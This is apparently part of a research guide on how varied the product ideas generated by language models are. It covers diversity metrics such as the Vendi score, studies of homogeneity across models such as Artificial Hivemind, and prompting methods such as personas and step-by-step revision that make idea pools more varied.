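The value of ρ is also hard to know. Girotra and colleagues expect ideas that address a similar need, or use a similar solution, to be of similar quality, so the quality of ideas in a pool full of lamps is probably somewhat correlated. But similar wording doesn't reliably indicate correlated quality. A lamp that dims when the roommate falls asleep and a lamp that turns redder as a deadline approaches have nearly the same description, but only one is useful. A blackout curtain and a vibrating alarm are described in very different words, but the value of both depends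 on how many students live with someone who keeps different hours.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, GPT-4's product ideas were much closer to one another in meaning than students' ideas were, but purchase intent varied about as much within GPT-4's pools as within the students'. This suggests that similarity in meaning can be only loosely connected to the spread in quality, so a curator should not use a text similarity score as ρ in the formula. The spread of careful ratings for a sample of ideas from one pool is a better guide because it estimates *s* × √(1−ρ) directly, though random disagreement between raters will inflate it.

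### Two measures of diversity

Measures of text diversity are still useful for checking whether a pool is repetitive. The most common is average cosine distance, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of all pairs of ideas. The cosine similarity of two ideas with embeddings **a** and **b** is **a**·**b** / (|**a**| |**b**|).

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* illustrates similarity with three products: an adjustable book holder, an adjustable laptop riser, and a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. Suppose the book holder and the laptop riser have a similarity of 0.8, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the strap. The distances are then 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, which average 0.67.

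The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct ideas. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted it from ecology, where ten equally common species count as ten, but ten species count as little more than one if nearly all the animals belong to the same species. To compute it for *n* ideas:

1. Put the similarity of every pair into an *n* × *n* table, with 1s on the diagonal.
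2. Divide the table by *n* and find its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are never negative and add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each is the share of the pool that belongs to one independent theme.
3. Compute exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), counting 0 × ln 0 as 0.

For the two stands and the strap, the eigenvalues are 0.608, 0.325 and 0.067, and the score is 2.34. The three products count as a little over two distinct ideas. Other sets of three can have the same average distance and a different score:

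| Three ideas | Similarities of the pairs | Average distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical, one unrelated | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| Two stands and a strap | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.67 | 2.34 |
| Three with equal overlap | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.67 | 2.70 |
| Three unrelated | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Average distance is the same for the first three sets, although one contains an exact duplicate. It also rises more slowly as a pool grows more varied, as Friedman and Dieng point out. In a large pool split evenly among unrelated kinds of product, going from four kinds to eight raises the average distance only from 0.75 to about 0.88 but doubles the Vendi score from 4 to 8. But the Vendi score can't exceed the number of ideas, so it is best to compare pools of equal size.

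Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 such measures on collections whose diversity they controlled. They separated variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread among them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Average distance ranked collections of Wikipedia sentences by diversity only about half as well as it ranked simulated data. The Vendi score consistently did better, and graph entropy did best overall. They advise against using average distance at all, but their collections held 10,000 items each, so the advice may not fully apply to a pool of forty product descriptions. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found a smaller difference on research proposals. The Vendi score agreed with experts on which set was more diverse in 87 percent of comparisons, and average distance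 agreed in 81 percent.

Both measures depend on the embedding model. When *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* switched to another embedding model, the Vendi score of its most varied teams fell from 8.08 to 5.85. The ranking of the five kinds of team stayed the same, except for two that swapped places in a near tie. A score is therefore useful for comparing pools under the same embedding model but means little on its own.

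Embeddings also reflect writing style. To measure this effect, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* used a model to rewrite all its human and GPT-4 ideas in the same neutral voice. Between 80 and 90 percent of the difference in similarity remained, so most of it came from content. A curator comparing models with very different writing styles could also have their ideas rewritten in one voice first.

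Neither measure accounts for quality, so Friedman and Dieng recommend pairing their score with a separate measure of quality. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* describes diversity as a means to better top ideas and more robust portfolios, not as a goal in itself.

A varied pool can still miss a whole region of possible ideas, such as everything to do with sleep. To check coverage, the same study measured the distance from each of 200 student ideas to the nearest idea in a model's pool. The average distance fell from 0.546 to 0.478 as the pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, so the larger pool came closer to the students' ideas. This check needs a reference set of human ideas, which a curator with a new brief will rarely have.

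## How alike the ideas of different models are

A second company's model is worth adding if it proposes ideas that the first would not have produced with more attempts. Most research addresses a slightly different question, whether models resemble one another more than people do, and on most tasks they clearly do. But answers from two models also tend to differ more than repeated answers from one model, so a second model usually adds something. It is harder to establish how much of that is new ideas and how much is new wording.

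### Seven models and 102 people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 22 language models and 102 people. In the Alternative Uses Test, respondents list creative uses for a common object, in this case a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In Forward Flow, they start with a word such as "candle" and give the next word that comes to mind, up to 20 times. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Models from one company may be alike because they share training data or a design, so the main comparison uses only seven models, each from a different organization, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B.

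Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring slightly higher on two tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. To measure how much respondents differed, Wenger and Kenett joined each respondent's answers to an item into one text and calculated the cosine distance between the texts' embeddings.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Difference in standard deviations |
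|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

Some of the gap on the Alternative Uses Test came from the way models phrase their answers. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the gap shrank to 1.1 standard deviations, which is still above the 0.8 commonly considered large. They also worried that some of the online participants had used chatbots, which would make the human answers more alike. But answers that earlier researchers had collected in person, before chatbots became common, varied about as much as the online ones.

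The preprint found almost no benefit from mixing models from different companies. On the Alternative Uses Test, the average distance was 0.441 for five Llama models and 0.445 for the unrelated models. The journal version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026), seems to have found a clearer difference, since PsyPost reports that models from the same company were more alike than models in general.

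These tests have two limitations for a curator. They compare models' answers with people's, but not with further answers from the same model. Each embedding also covers a whole list, so two models that share eight uses for a fork and differ on two will look nearly identical, even though the curator may want the uses that differ.

### Fifty answers from each of 25 models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot and had 25 models answer each one 50 times at a temperature of 1.0. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, made by an American one, reached 0.81 and used some of the same phrases to advertise an iPhone case. Two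 models gave the same motto for a social media page, but both were Qwen models.

Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request, picked out the 50 most similar and counted how many models had written them. On average, the 50 came from about eight models, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own distinct kind of answer. The researchers call this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind" and warn that combining models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

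Its best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, most answers fell into a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the claim that the answers form just two clusters. (Wording differs between versions of *Artificial Hivemind*, one of which refers more cautiously to two visible regions of the plot.) They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 label what each answer compared time to:

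| Comparison | Share of the 750 answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some answers offered several metaphors. Another 32 comparisons were even rarer. Three clustering methods also found more than two groups for each of twelve topics, and time was among the least varied. In the data Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 of their models, the river appeared in 90.2 percent of answers and weaving in only 3.3 percent.

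The answers contain one dominant idea and many rare ones. The rare ones are useful to a curator because they show that the models can produce other metaphors without retraining. But many of them came from five models that often replied with several options. Among the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor, 85.1 percent used the river. At that rate, a curator who asked each of the 15 models for a single metaphor could expect about 13 of them to give the river.

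### Similar compared with what

Jiang and colleagues give one reference point for their similarity scores, random pairs of answers to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. A score of 0.8 looks extremely high by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same request would score above that range, because they share a topic, a language and often a format. For example, descriptions of a blackout curtain and a vibrating alarm written for the same dormitory brief would both mention students, sleep and a price under $50, even though the products are different.

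A better baseline is the similarity between two answers to the same request that contain different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Schaeffer and colleagues identified such pairs in two ways. When a model labeled the ideas, the median similarity was 0.70, and 20 percent of the pairs scored above 0.8. When an algorithm grouped the embeddings, the median was 0.72, and 32 percent scored above 0.8. A score above 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea.

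This stricter comparison reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2 percent of pairs scored above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, which is two to three times the rate for different ideas. However, those pairs came from the same model, so they are better evidence that a model repeats itself than that models from different companies produce similar ideas.

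If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, we would expect 50 answers to come from about 22 models, as they would if drawn at random from the 1,250. The actual count of eight is closer to one than to 22, which suggests that each model's answers kept a good deal of their own character. Nobody has measured this count for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

The most important missing comparison is with people. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and if most people would also choose it, the models may just reflect human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three requests but discarded the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. They leave open whether the hivemind is real.

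Which baseline is suitable depends on the decision:

| Question | What to compare different models with |
|---|---|
| Will a second model add to the pool? | More answers from the first model |
| Would a group of people give a more varied pool? | Different people answering the same brief |
| Have two models proposed the same idea? | Answers to the same brief that contain different ideas |

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) provides the first two comparisons on the same prompts. Its 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages come from a collection that also contains volunteers' answers. Twenty-three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, answered each prompt 50 times.

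| Pair of answers to the same prompt | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two answers from one model | 0.857 |
| Answers from two different models | 0.750 |
| Answers from two different people | 0.657 |

Switching to another model closed about half the gap in variety between one model and a human group. The models' ideas were more alike than people's in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, one of the languages the models handled worst.

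These averages give a rough estimate of how much variety several models could add to a pool of forty ideas, which contains 780 pairs. If all the ideas come from one model, the average similarity is 0.857. If two models contribute twenty each, 400 of the pairs are between different models and the average falls to 0.802. With four models contributing ten each, 600 pairs are between models and the average is 0.775. Adding the second model therefore achieves two-thirds of the reduction in similarity that four models achieve, and adding more models would not take the average below 0.750.

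The human baseline has weaknesses. It had only about three answers per prompt, and these averaged 585 characters, compared with 2,337 for the models' answers. Davey and colleagues repeated the comparison between one model's answers and people's with other embedding models, with a measure based on shared strings of characters, and with texts cut to 500 characters. The gap remained each time. They did not run these checks on the figure for different models, which is the figure that matters most to someone deciding whether to add another model.

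Adding a model from a second company seems to increase variety less when the task is more specialized. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) asked 12 leading models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI to propose research hypotheses, including ones that would extend a published paper. Answers from different companies' models had a similarity of 0.64, nearly as high as the similarity between repeated answers from one model. A request tied to one paper probably leaves less room for variety than a request for a dormitory product.

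### The same content in different words

Embeddings also reflect writing style, so some of the extra distance between two companies' models may not be useful to a curator. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures to separate the content of answers from their style.

To check the measures against human judgment, eight annotators first rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning. The usual embedding score correlated at 0.417 with their ratings, while a method that matches the two texts sentence by sentence correlated at 0.606. One pair with an embedding similarity of 0.852 received only 3 out of 5 for similarity of meaning and 1 out of 5 for similarity of form.

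The models' answers to 279 prompts then gave these average distances:

| Measure | Within one model | Between models | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 74% |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 22% |
| Use of headers | 0.080 | 0.404 | 405% |

The 74 percent increase on the first measure is almost the same as in the multilingual data, where the distance rises from 0.143 to 0.250. The increase is much smaller on the measure that matches human judgments of meaning more closely. Models differ most in formatting and in how they open and close an answer, so some of what a second model appears to add is its style.

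Qiu and colleagues summarize each measure in a score that shows again how much the reference matters:

*N* = (*D*ᵣₐₙ − *D*ᵦ) / (*D*ᵣₐₙ − *D*ᵥ)

Here *D*ᵦ is the distance between models, *D*ᵥ the distance within one model, and *D*ᵣₐₙ the distance between random answers, mostly to different prompts. A score of 1 means that two models differ no more than one model differs from itself. For whole-answer embeddings, the distance between models is three-quarters larger than the distance within one model, but *N* is (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101), or 0.905, which makes the models look almost interchangeable. The score is high largely because answers to unrelated prompts are so far apart. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same weakness in *Artificial Hivemind*.

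Newer models' ideas are at least as alike as those of older models. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the Alternative Uses Test, the average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 among the earliest releases to below 0.40 among the latest. On the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The study used one answer per model to each request and had no human comparison.

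Qiu and colleagues followed five model families from 2024 to 2026 and found that each model's own answers became more alike, while the distance between models grew on 14 of the 21 measures where it changed reliably. They also found convergence in overall meaning, which is what Patel and colleagues measured, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to. Models may be settling on the same general answers while their differences in detail and wording persist or grow. In a short product idea, most of the value to the curator is in the general answer.

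### Why models resemble one another

Wenger, quoted by Duke University, says commercial models produce similar ideas because they have all learned from the same dataset, "the entirety of the internet", and have the same goal. Companies also train models on text that other models wrote, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because it is mixed into data from the web. Argus Lab's *AI and creativity* (2024) expects the web to supply more of this text as people post more of it online. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and model-written text as possible causes, but companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell how much each contributes.

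Researchers can more easily study which stage of training makes answers less varied. A company first pretrains a base model to predict text from a very large collection. It then fine-tunes the model on example answers and usually continues with training that rewards preferred or correct responses. Many researchers blame the stages after pretraining for the loss of variety. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) measured the similarity of repeated answers after each of these stages in four open models. Similarity was already high after fine-tuning on examples, before any reward for preferred answers, and the remaining stages raised it only modestly.

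To test whether fine-tuning creates a model's preference for certain ideas or reveals an existing one, researchers trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. None of the metaphors was about the five test topics, which included time, doubt and hope. The trained model still had a favorite comparison for four of the five topics.

The researchers then added one metaphor per topic to the training examples. When the added metaphor used the comparison that the model already favored, that comparison's share of answers rose to between 48 and 92 percent. When it used the model's sixth choice, the share was only 1 to 12 percent. A deliberately odd metaphor, in which time was a sandwich, had no effect, and 48 percent of the metaphors for time were still about rivers. The model began using the odd comparison only when the training data repeated it five to seven times.

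Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences from pretraining. Base models also converged on favorite answers when the prompt gave them examples or asked them to act as an assistant. The evidence is good for metaphors in one small model, but it doesn't directly explain why different companies' models agree. How often a comparison appeared in the pretraining text did not by itself predict whether it would dominate.

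Still, this fits the findings of Qiu and colleagues, who followed models through training and found that each model's characteristic way of responding emerged during fine-tuning. Different companies' models could tend to produce similar ideas because they are pretrained on much the same web text, while separate fine-tuning could give those ideas different styles. If so, a curator can't rely on switching to another company's model to avoid the obvious answers, and may need to change the brief or the context as well.

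### When many people use the same model

Other studies measure how alike people's work becomes when they use AI. This is a separate effect because a person can reject or rewrite the model's suggestions before settling on a final idea. Doshi and Hauser (2024) compared writers who had access to ideas from GPT-4 with writers who worked alone. According to Patel and colleagues, judges found the assisted stories more creative and better written, but the stories were also more alike.

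A dispute over product ideas followed the same pattern. Lee and Chung (2024) ran six randomized experiments in which people designed toys, chose gifts or found new uses for household items. Those who used ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, produced ideas that were 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations more creative than those of people who searched the web or had no help. *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the main results from the original data and code.

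Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, reanalyzed the experiments to measure how much the ideas overlapped. In one task, participants invented a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94 percent of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT shared concepts with others in the group. Penn Today reports that every idea from the group without AI was unique. These results come from one task, and the exact percentages depend on what counts as a shared concept.

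Lee and Chung replied in 2025, but the two sets of findings are compatible. Lee and Chung had outside evaluators rate each participant's single idea for qualities such as innovativeness, while Meincke and colleagues measured how diverse the ideas were as a group.

Everyone in the assisted groups used the same chatbot, so these experiments don't show what would happen if each person used a different one. Wenger and Kenett compared models with this possibility in mind, and the similarity they found suggests that different chatbots would restore only part of the lost variety. But they tested the models without people to choose among the suggestions and change them.

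For a single curator, the effect on groups of users is mainly a competitive risk. A manufacturer could have forty varied ideas for the dormitory brief and still launch the same lamp as a rival that sent a similar brief to the same models. The manufacturer cannot detect this risk from the diversity of its own ideas, because the duplicate is in the rival's pool.

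## Choosing the generators: one model, several models, personas or human problems

A curator who wants a better pool of ideas can switch models, add models from other companies, or change each session's context. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* compared all three on a brief much like the dormitory one: new physical products for American college students, priced under about $50.

### What students would buy

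The human ideas came from a product design course in 2021, before chatbots were common. Fifty students had thought up products independently, and the researchers randomly selected 200 of their ideas. GPT-4 generated another 200 in 2023, half from the students' prompt and half from the same prompt with six well-rated ideas from another class added as examples.

About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", and the researchers converted these ratings to a score from 0 to 100 percent. A separate panel rated novelty in a similar way.

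| | Students | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase intent | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the 40 best | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |

An idea from GPT-4 was seven times as likely as a student's to be among the 40 with the highest purchase intent. Better writing doesn't seem to explain this, because rewriting the students' ideas in GPT-4's style did not reliably raise their scores. The benefit of adding examples is less certain, since the difference between GPT-4's ideas with and without examples fell just short of statistical significance.

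GPT-4's advantage came from familiar products. The researchers split all 400 ideas at the median for purchase intent and at the median for novelty. Students and GPT-4 each had 48 ideas above both medians, but GPT-4 had 74 ideas with high purchase intent and low novelty, while the students had 30. Based on these results, a manufacturer that only wants sales would choose GPT-4, but one that also wants something new would find as many candidates among the students' ideas.

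### How little a pool of four models added

To compare diversity, the researchers generated 2,000 ideas with each of several models and sampled 100 at a time. They also built a mixed pool with 25 ideas from each of four models made by different companies: GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The scores below are average cosine distances, so a higher score means more diverse ideas.

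| Source of 100 ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, the best single model | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had picked | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step revision | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
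| GPT-4o with the plain brief | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, each idea made bolder twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

The pool's score was not reliably different from the students', and according to the study, pooling "works extremely well". But the pool beat GPT-4 Turbo, the best single model, by only 0.007. The students' score differs by almost that much between a sample of 100 ideas (0.773) and all 200 (0.779), so the gain from pooling is too small to base a decision on.

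The pool's score of 0.763 looks better against the average of its four models, which scored 0.756, 0.752, 0.752 and 0.682 on their own, or about 0.736 on average. Of the 4,950 pairs of ideas in the pool, 1,200 come from the same model and 3,750 from two different ones. If the same-model pairs average 0.736, the others must average about 0.772. Two ideas from different companies' models were therefore about as far apart as two students' ideas. GPT-4 Turbo's own ideas were already so varied that pooling had little room to improve on them.

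Pooling ideas from several models seems most useful as protection against choosing a poor one. Someone who picked OpenAI's o3-mini when it was released in January 2025 would have got ideas with a diversity of 0.495, many of them for desk organizers. A curator with no time to test models can avoid that risk by using several.

This result is limited in two ways. The four models date from April 2024 to February 2025, so the gain from pooling today's models could be larger or smaller. The researchers also collected purchase-intent ratings only for the students' ideas and the two original GPT-4 pools, not for the mixed pool or any of the GPT-4o pools in the table, so we can't tell from the scores which source had the best idea.

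### Why separate sessions repeat a favorite idea

The least diverse pool came from 100 sessions of GPT-4o that each produced a single idea. This is the purest form of a nominal group, a setup that does well in research on people. But unlike different people, fresh sessions of one model all draw from the same distribution, so the same idea is the most likely one in every session.

Suppose a model's first idea is a lamp 50 percent of the time, a curtain 30 percent and a pillow 20 percent. The chance that two separate sessions give the same product is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 percent. Three separate sessions cover all three products only 18 percent of the time. A single session that asks for three different products will usually cover them all, because its earlier ideas are in the context.

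This problem has become worse in at least one recent model. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* asked people and models for fitness product ideas and sorted each idea by the area of fitness it addressed, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. Ten identical ideas would cover three categories, one of each type. On average, the first ideas of ten people covered 14.3 categories, and those of ten GPT-4o sessions covered 8.7. A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 9.1. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in August 2026, reached only 4.2, so nearly all its sessions began with much the same product.

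Training on human preferences is one likely cause of the loss of variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favor answers that already had a high probability in the base model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training on their choices makes conventional answers more likely. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research that also attributes the loss to this stage of training rather than to the sampling settings. But Fortier and colleagues found that most of the similarity was there before this stage. Depending on the model and the data, fine-tuned models can also be more varied than the text they should match.

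A curator can check whether a model has a favorite answer. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) took 30 samples per prompt and called a prompt biased if at least 20 of them gave the same answer even though many answers were valid. The bias is deep if it persists when the question is reframed, and shallow if it doesn't. For the dormitory brief, a shallow preference for lamps would disappear if the curator asked about "shared bedrooms" or "student housing" instead, while a deep one would require a bigger change to the brief.

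Generating more ideas also helps, though slowly. GPT-4o's coverage of the students' ideas was still improving when its pool reached 1,000 ideas, but the student idea that was hardest to match was still far away, at a distance of 0.711, compared with 0.762 for a pool of 100.

Some of the ideas the models missed may not have been very good. Among the students' ideas, purchase intent was about 3 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 of distance from the nearest GPT-4 idea. However, the relationship was weak, and an average is little evidence of whether any one of the distant ideas was exceptionally good.

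### Personas, constraints and problems from real people

The ideas GPT-4o favors depend on its context, so the researchers started each session with a different piece of text, called a seed. They ran 20 sessions of 100 ideas for each kind of seed. Some seeds were personas of students with different lives, such as a nursing student who works night shifts or an aerospace engineering student in a rocketry club. Others were constraints that ruled out easy answers, for example by requiring that the product fold flat to fit in an envelope.

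Personas raised GPT-4o's diversity from 0.679 to 0.757, roughly the level of the best single model. Constraints raised it to 0.735. The sonnets also changed the context but added almost no diversity, so the seed probably has to relate to the task.

Stranger seeds were not always better. The researchers tested five levels of each kind and measured how much more alike the ideas were than the students' ideas:

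| Level | Personas | Excess similarity | Constraints | Excess similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearly identical business students | 0.088 | Mild: comes in more than one color | 0.053 |
| 2 | Wealthy professionals | 0.048 | Practical: must be stackable | 0.082 |
| 3 | Students with varied backgrounds | 0.029 | Demanding: must be edible or food-safe | 0.044 |
| 4 | Unusual people, such as a falconer | 0.037 | Extreme: must fit inside a walnut shell | 0.018 |
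| 5 | Outlandish, such as a sentient cloud | 0.055 | Surreal: made of solidified moonlight | 0.040 |

The best personas were varied members of the target market, and the best constraints were extreme but physically possible. Outlandish personas made the ideas less like the students' but still similar to one another. Requiring a product to fit inside a walnut shell adds diversity, but the study didn't test whether students would pay for such a product.

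Personas can also fail to make ideas more varied. The same paper reanalyzed business ideas for a circular economy that Boussioux and colleagues had collected for a 2024 study. In all four comparisons, GPT-4's ideas were more alike with random personas than without them. In one, average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560. Those pools had only 30 ideas each, but the result is a good reason to test a set of personas before relying on it.

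When generation starts from human problems, people identify a need and the model proposes products to meet it. GPT-4o received one student idea at a time and wrote ten products that solved the same problem in another way. The researchers kept one of the ten at random. The resulting pool scored 0.739. Its variety came largely from the 100 student ideas, and a curator who already has that many varied ideas has less need of a model. The method makes more sense when people can supply problems but not products. For example, a residence adviser could list twenty complaints about shared rooms, such as a roommate's 6 a.m. alarm, without having a solution to any.

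Asking for bolder ideas made the pool less diverse. The researchers took 100 ideas and twice told GPT-4o to make each one bolder, and it added a scent to many of the products. GPT-4o evidently tended to make ideas bolder in the same way, just as it tended to propose the same product. The researchers also had it revise each idea separately, without telling it to make the ideas differ from one another.

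### Combining personas with step-by-step revision

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* explains these results by two causes of repetition. Different sessions start in the same place, and each session then stays close to its own early ideas, which psychologists call fixation in people. Personas should help vary the starting points, but they might worsen fixation because each persona stays in the context throughout its session.

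To test this, the researchers compared 99 people with 99 model sessions per condition. Each person and each session came up with ten ideas for fitness products. One set of personas contained well-known fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founders of Peloton and Lululemon. The other set contained ordinary characters drawn at random from a public dataset, including a dairy farmer and a retired accountant. In the step-by-step condition, the model first wrote ten short titles, then revised the list to make the ideas bolder and more different from each other, and finally described each product.

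Fitness area, need and product form can be combined in 810 ways. The table shows how many of these combinations the ideas covered. The 99 people's ideas covered 208.

| Condition | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain brief | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Step-by-step revision | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Entrepreneur personas | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and step-by-step revision | 264 | 274 | 263 |

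The combination covered more than the human group with all three models, two of which are from 2026. This makes it the best-replicated way to diversify a single model's ideas. Ordinary personas covered more than entrepreneur personas with all three models, though the gap was smaller with the newer ones. Entrepreneur personas did slightly better on one other measure.

With GPT-4o, each further idea in a plain session added about 1.02 new categories, the same as for people. Ordinary personas had the expected side effect of lowering this to 0.88, and step-by-step revision raised it to 1.07. People who followed a similar procedure did not benefit.

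It is less clear which step causes the improvement. The step-by-step sessions wrote all ten ideas together, while the other sessions wrote them one at a time. When GPT-4o instead revised ten finished ideas from the plain sessions, the number of combinations among 830 ideas rose only from 85 to 103, compared with 152 for the full procedure. So a curator should ask for short titles first and revise those, because revision achieves much less once the descriptions exist.

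The study's main limitation is that it measured variety but not quality. Two studies of other ways to vary the prompt scored quality with software instead of human raters, and their results differ on how much these methods reduce it.

Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, collected stories, slogans and unusual uses for objects from GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They added one sentence telling each separate session to make its response stand out from others the same task might produce. This raised average distance by 0.04 to 0.06 and quality scores by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, and used about 10 percent more tokens. They got more diversity by first having the model propose five broad directions and dividing the sessions equally among them. For the dormitory brief, those directions might be sleep, storage, food, noise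 and privacy.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Many Modes*, searched automatically for a set of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a request. Each new prompt had to meet a minimum standard of quality and produce answers as different as possible from those of the prompts already chosen. Across four tasks and three open-weight models, diversity rose from 1.92 to 3.43 on a five-point scale and novelty from 1.00 to 3.34, while quality fell from 3.72 to 3.30. Chen and colleagues also note that prompts worded differently can produce very similar answers. This applies to personas too, so the curator should choose them by the ideas they produce, not by how different they sound.

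### When a weaker model joins the group

A second model may also be worse than the first. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) tested this with 155 open-ended questions, such as how to detect a new fundamental force, from six scientific fields. They compared 19 models from eight providers, some in several versions, and then combined the best ones.

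Their score counts the ideas a model produces before a run ends. The model proposes one idea at a time, with its earlier ideas in the context. The run ends when an idea's novelty (1 minus its highest similarity to an earlier idea) is below 0.15, or when a judge model gives it less than 15 out of 100 for coherence. GPT-4o averaged about 10 ideas per question. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged about 18, and between 31 and 35 when it generated intermediate reasoning first. A long list of mediocre ideas can score very well, because the score only tests whether a model avoids repetition and nonsense.

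Mathur and colleagues combined models in several ways:

- A router sent every question in a field to the model with the highest score in that field. It matched or beat the best single model everywhere, but this was almost guaranteed, because the researchers had picked the winners on the same questions.
- The five best models took turns adding to one shared list, with better models chosen more often. This group beat every single model. It still did so when the weaker of the five contributed more.
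- A group with the best model from each of five companies scored below the best single model.
- The five best models each proposed an idea at every step, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet selected one of the five for the list without knowing which model had written it. This version had the highest score of all.

The third result is a reason not to choose members only because different companies made them. Mathur and colleagues conclude that members must also reach a certain level of ability. Their scoring exaggerates the penalty for including a weak member, however, because one bad idea from any member ends the run for the whole group.

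Two models that score 35 and 10 on their own would average about 16 ideas if they contributed equally, well below the midpoint of 22.5. This rough estimate assumes that each idea from a given model has the same chance of ending the run, which works out to 1 in 36 for the first model and 1 in 11 for the second.

A weak member does less harm to an idea pool, because the curator can discard its ideas. Suppose a second model supplies twenty of the forty ideas and all twenty are worthless. By the formula for the best of *N* ideas, a perfect selector loses only about 0.29 standard deviations of quality, the difference between the best of forty and the best of twenty. A selector who picks at random loses half the gap between the two models' averages. A curator who chooses well can therefore tolerate a weaker generator.

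The success of the fourth setup is also hard to attribute to the mix of models, because the setup generated five candidates for every place on the list and had a selector choose among them. Mathur and colleagues don't report a fair comparison, in which the best single model would propose five candidates to the same selector. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were among the strongest models they tested, all date from the first half of 2025.

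### A procedure for choosing generators

For a pool of forty ideas, the evidence supports testing the models first, then varying the context, and adding a second model only if it contributes something:

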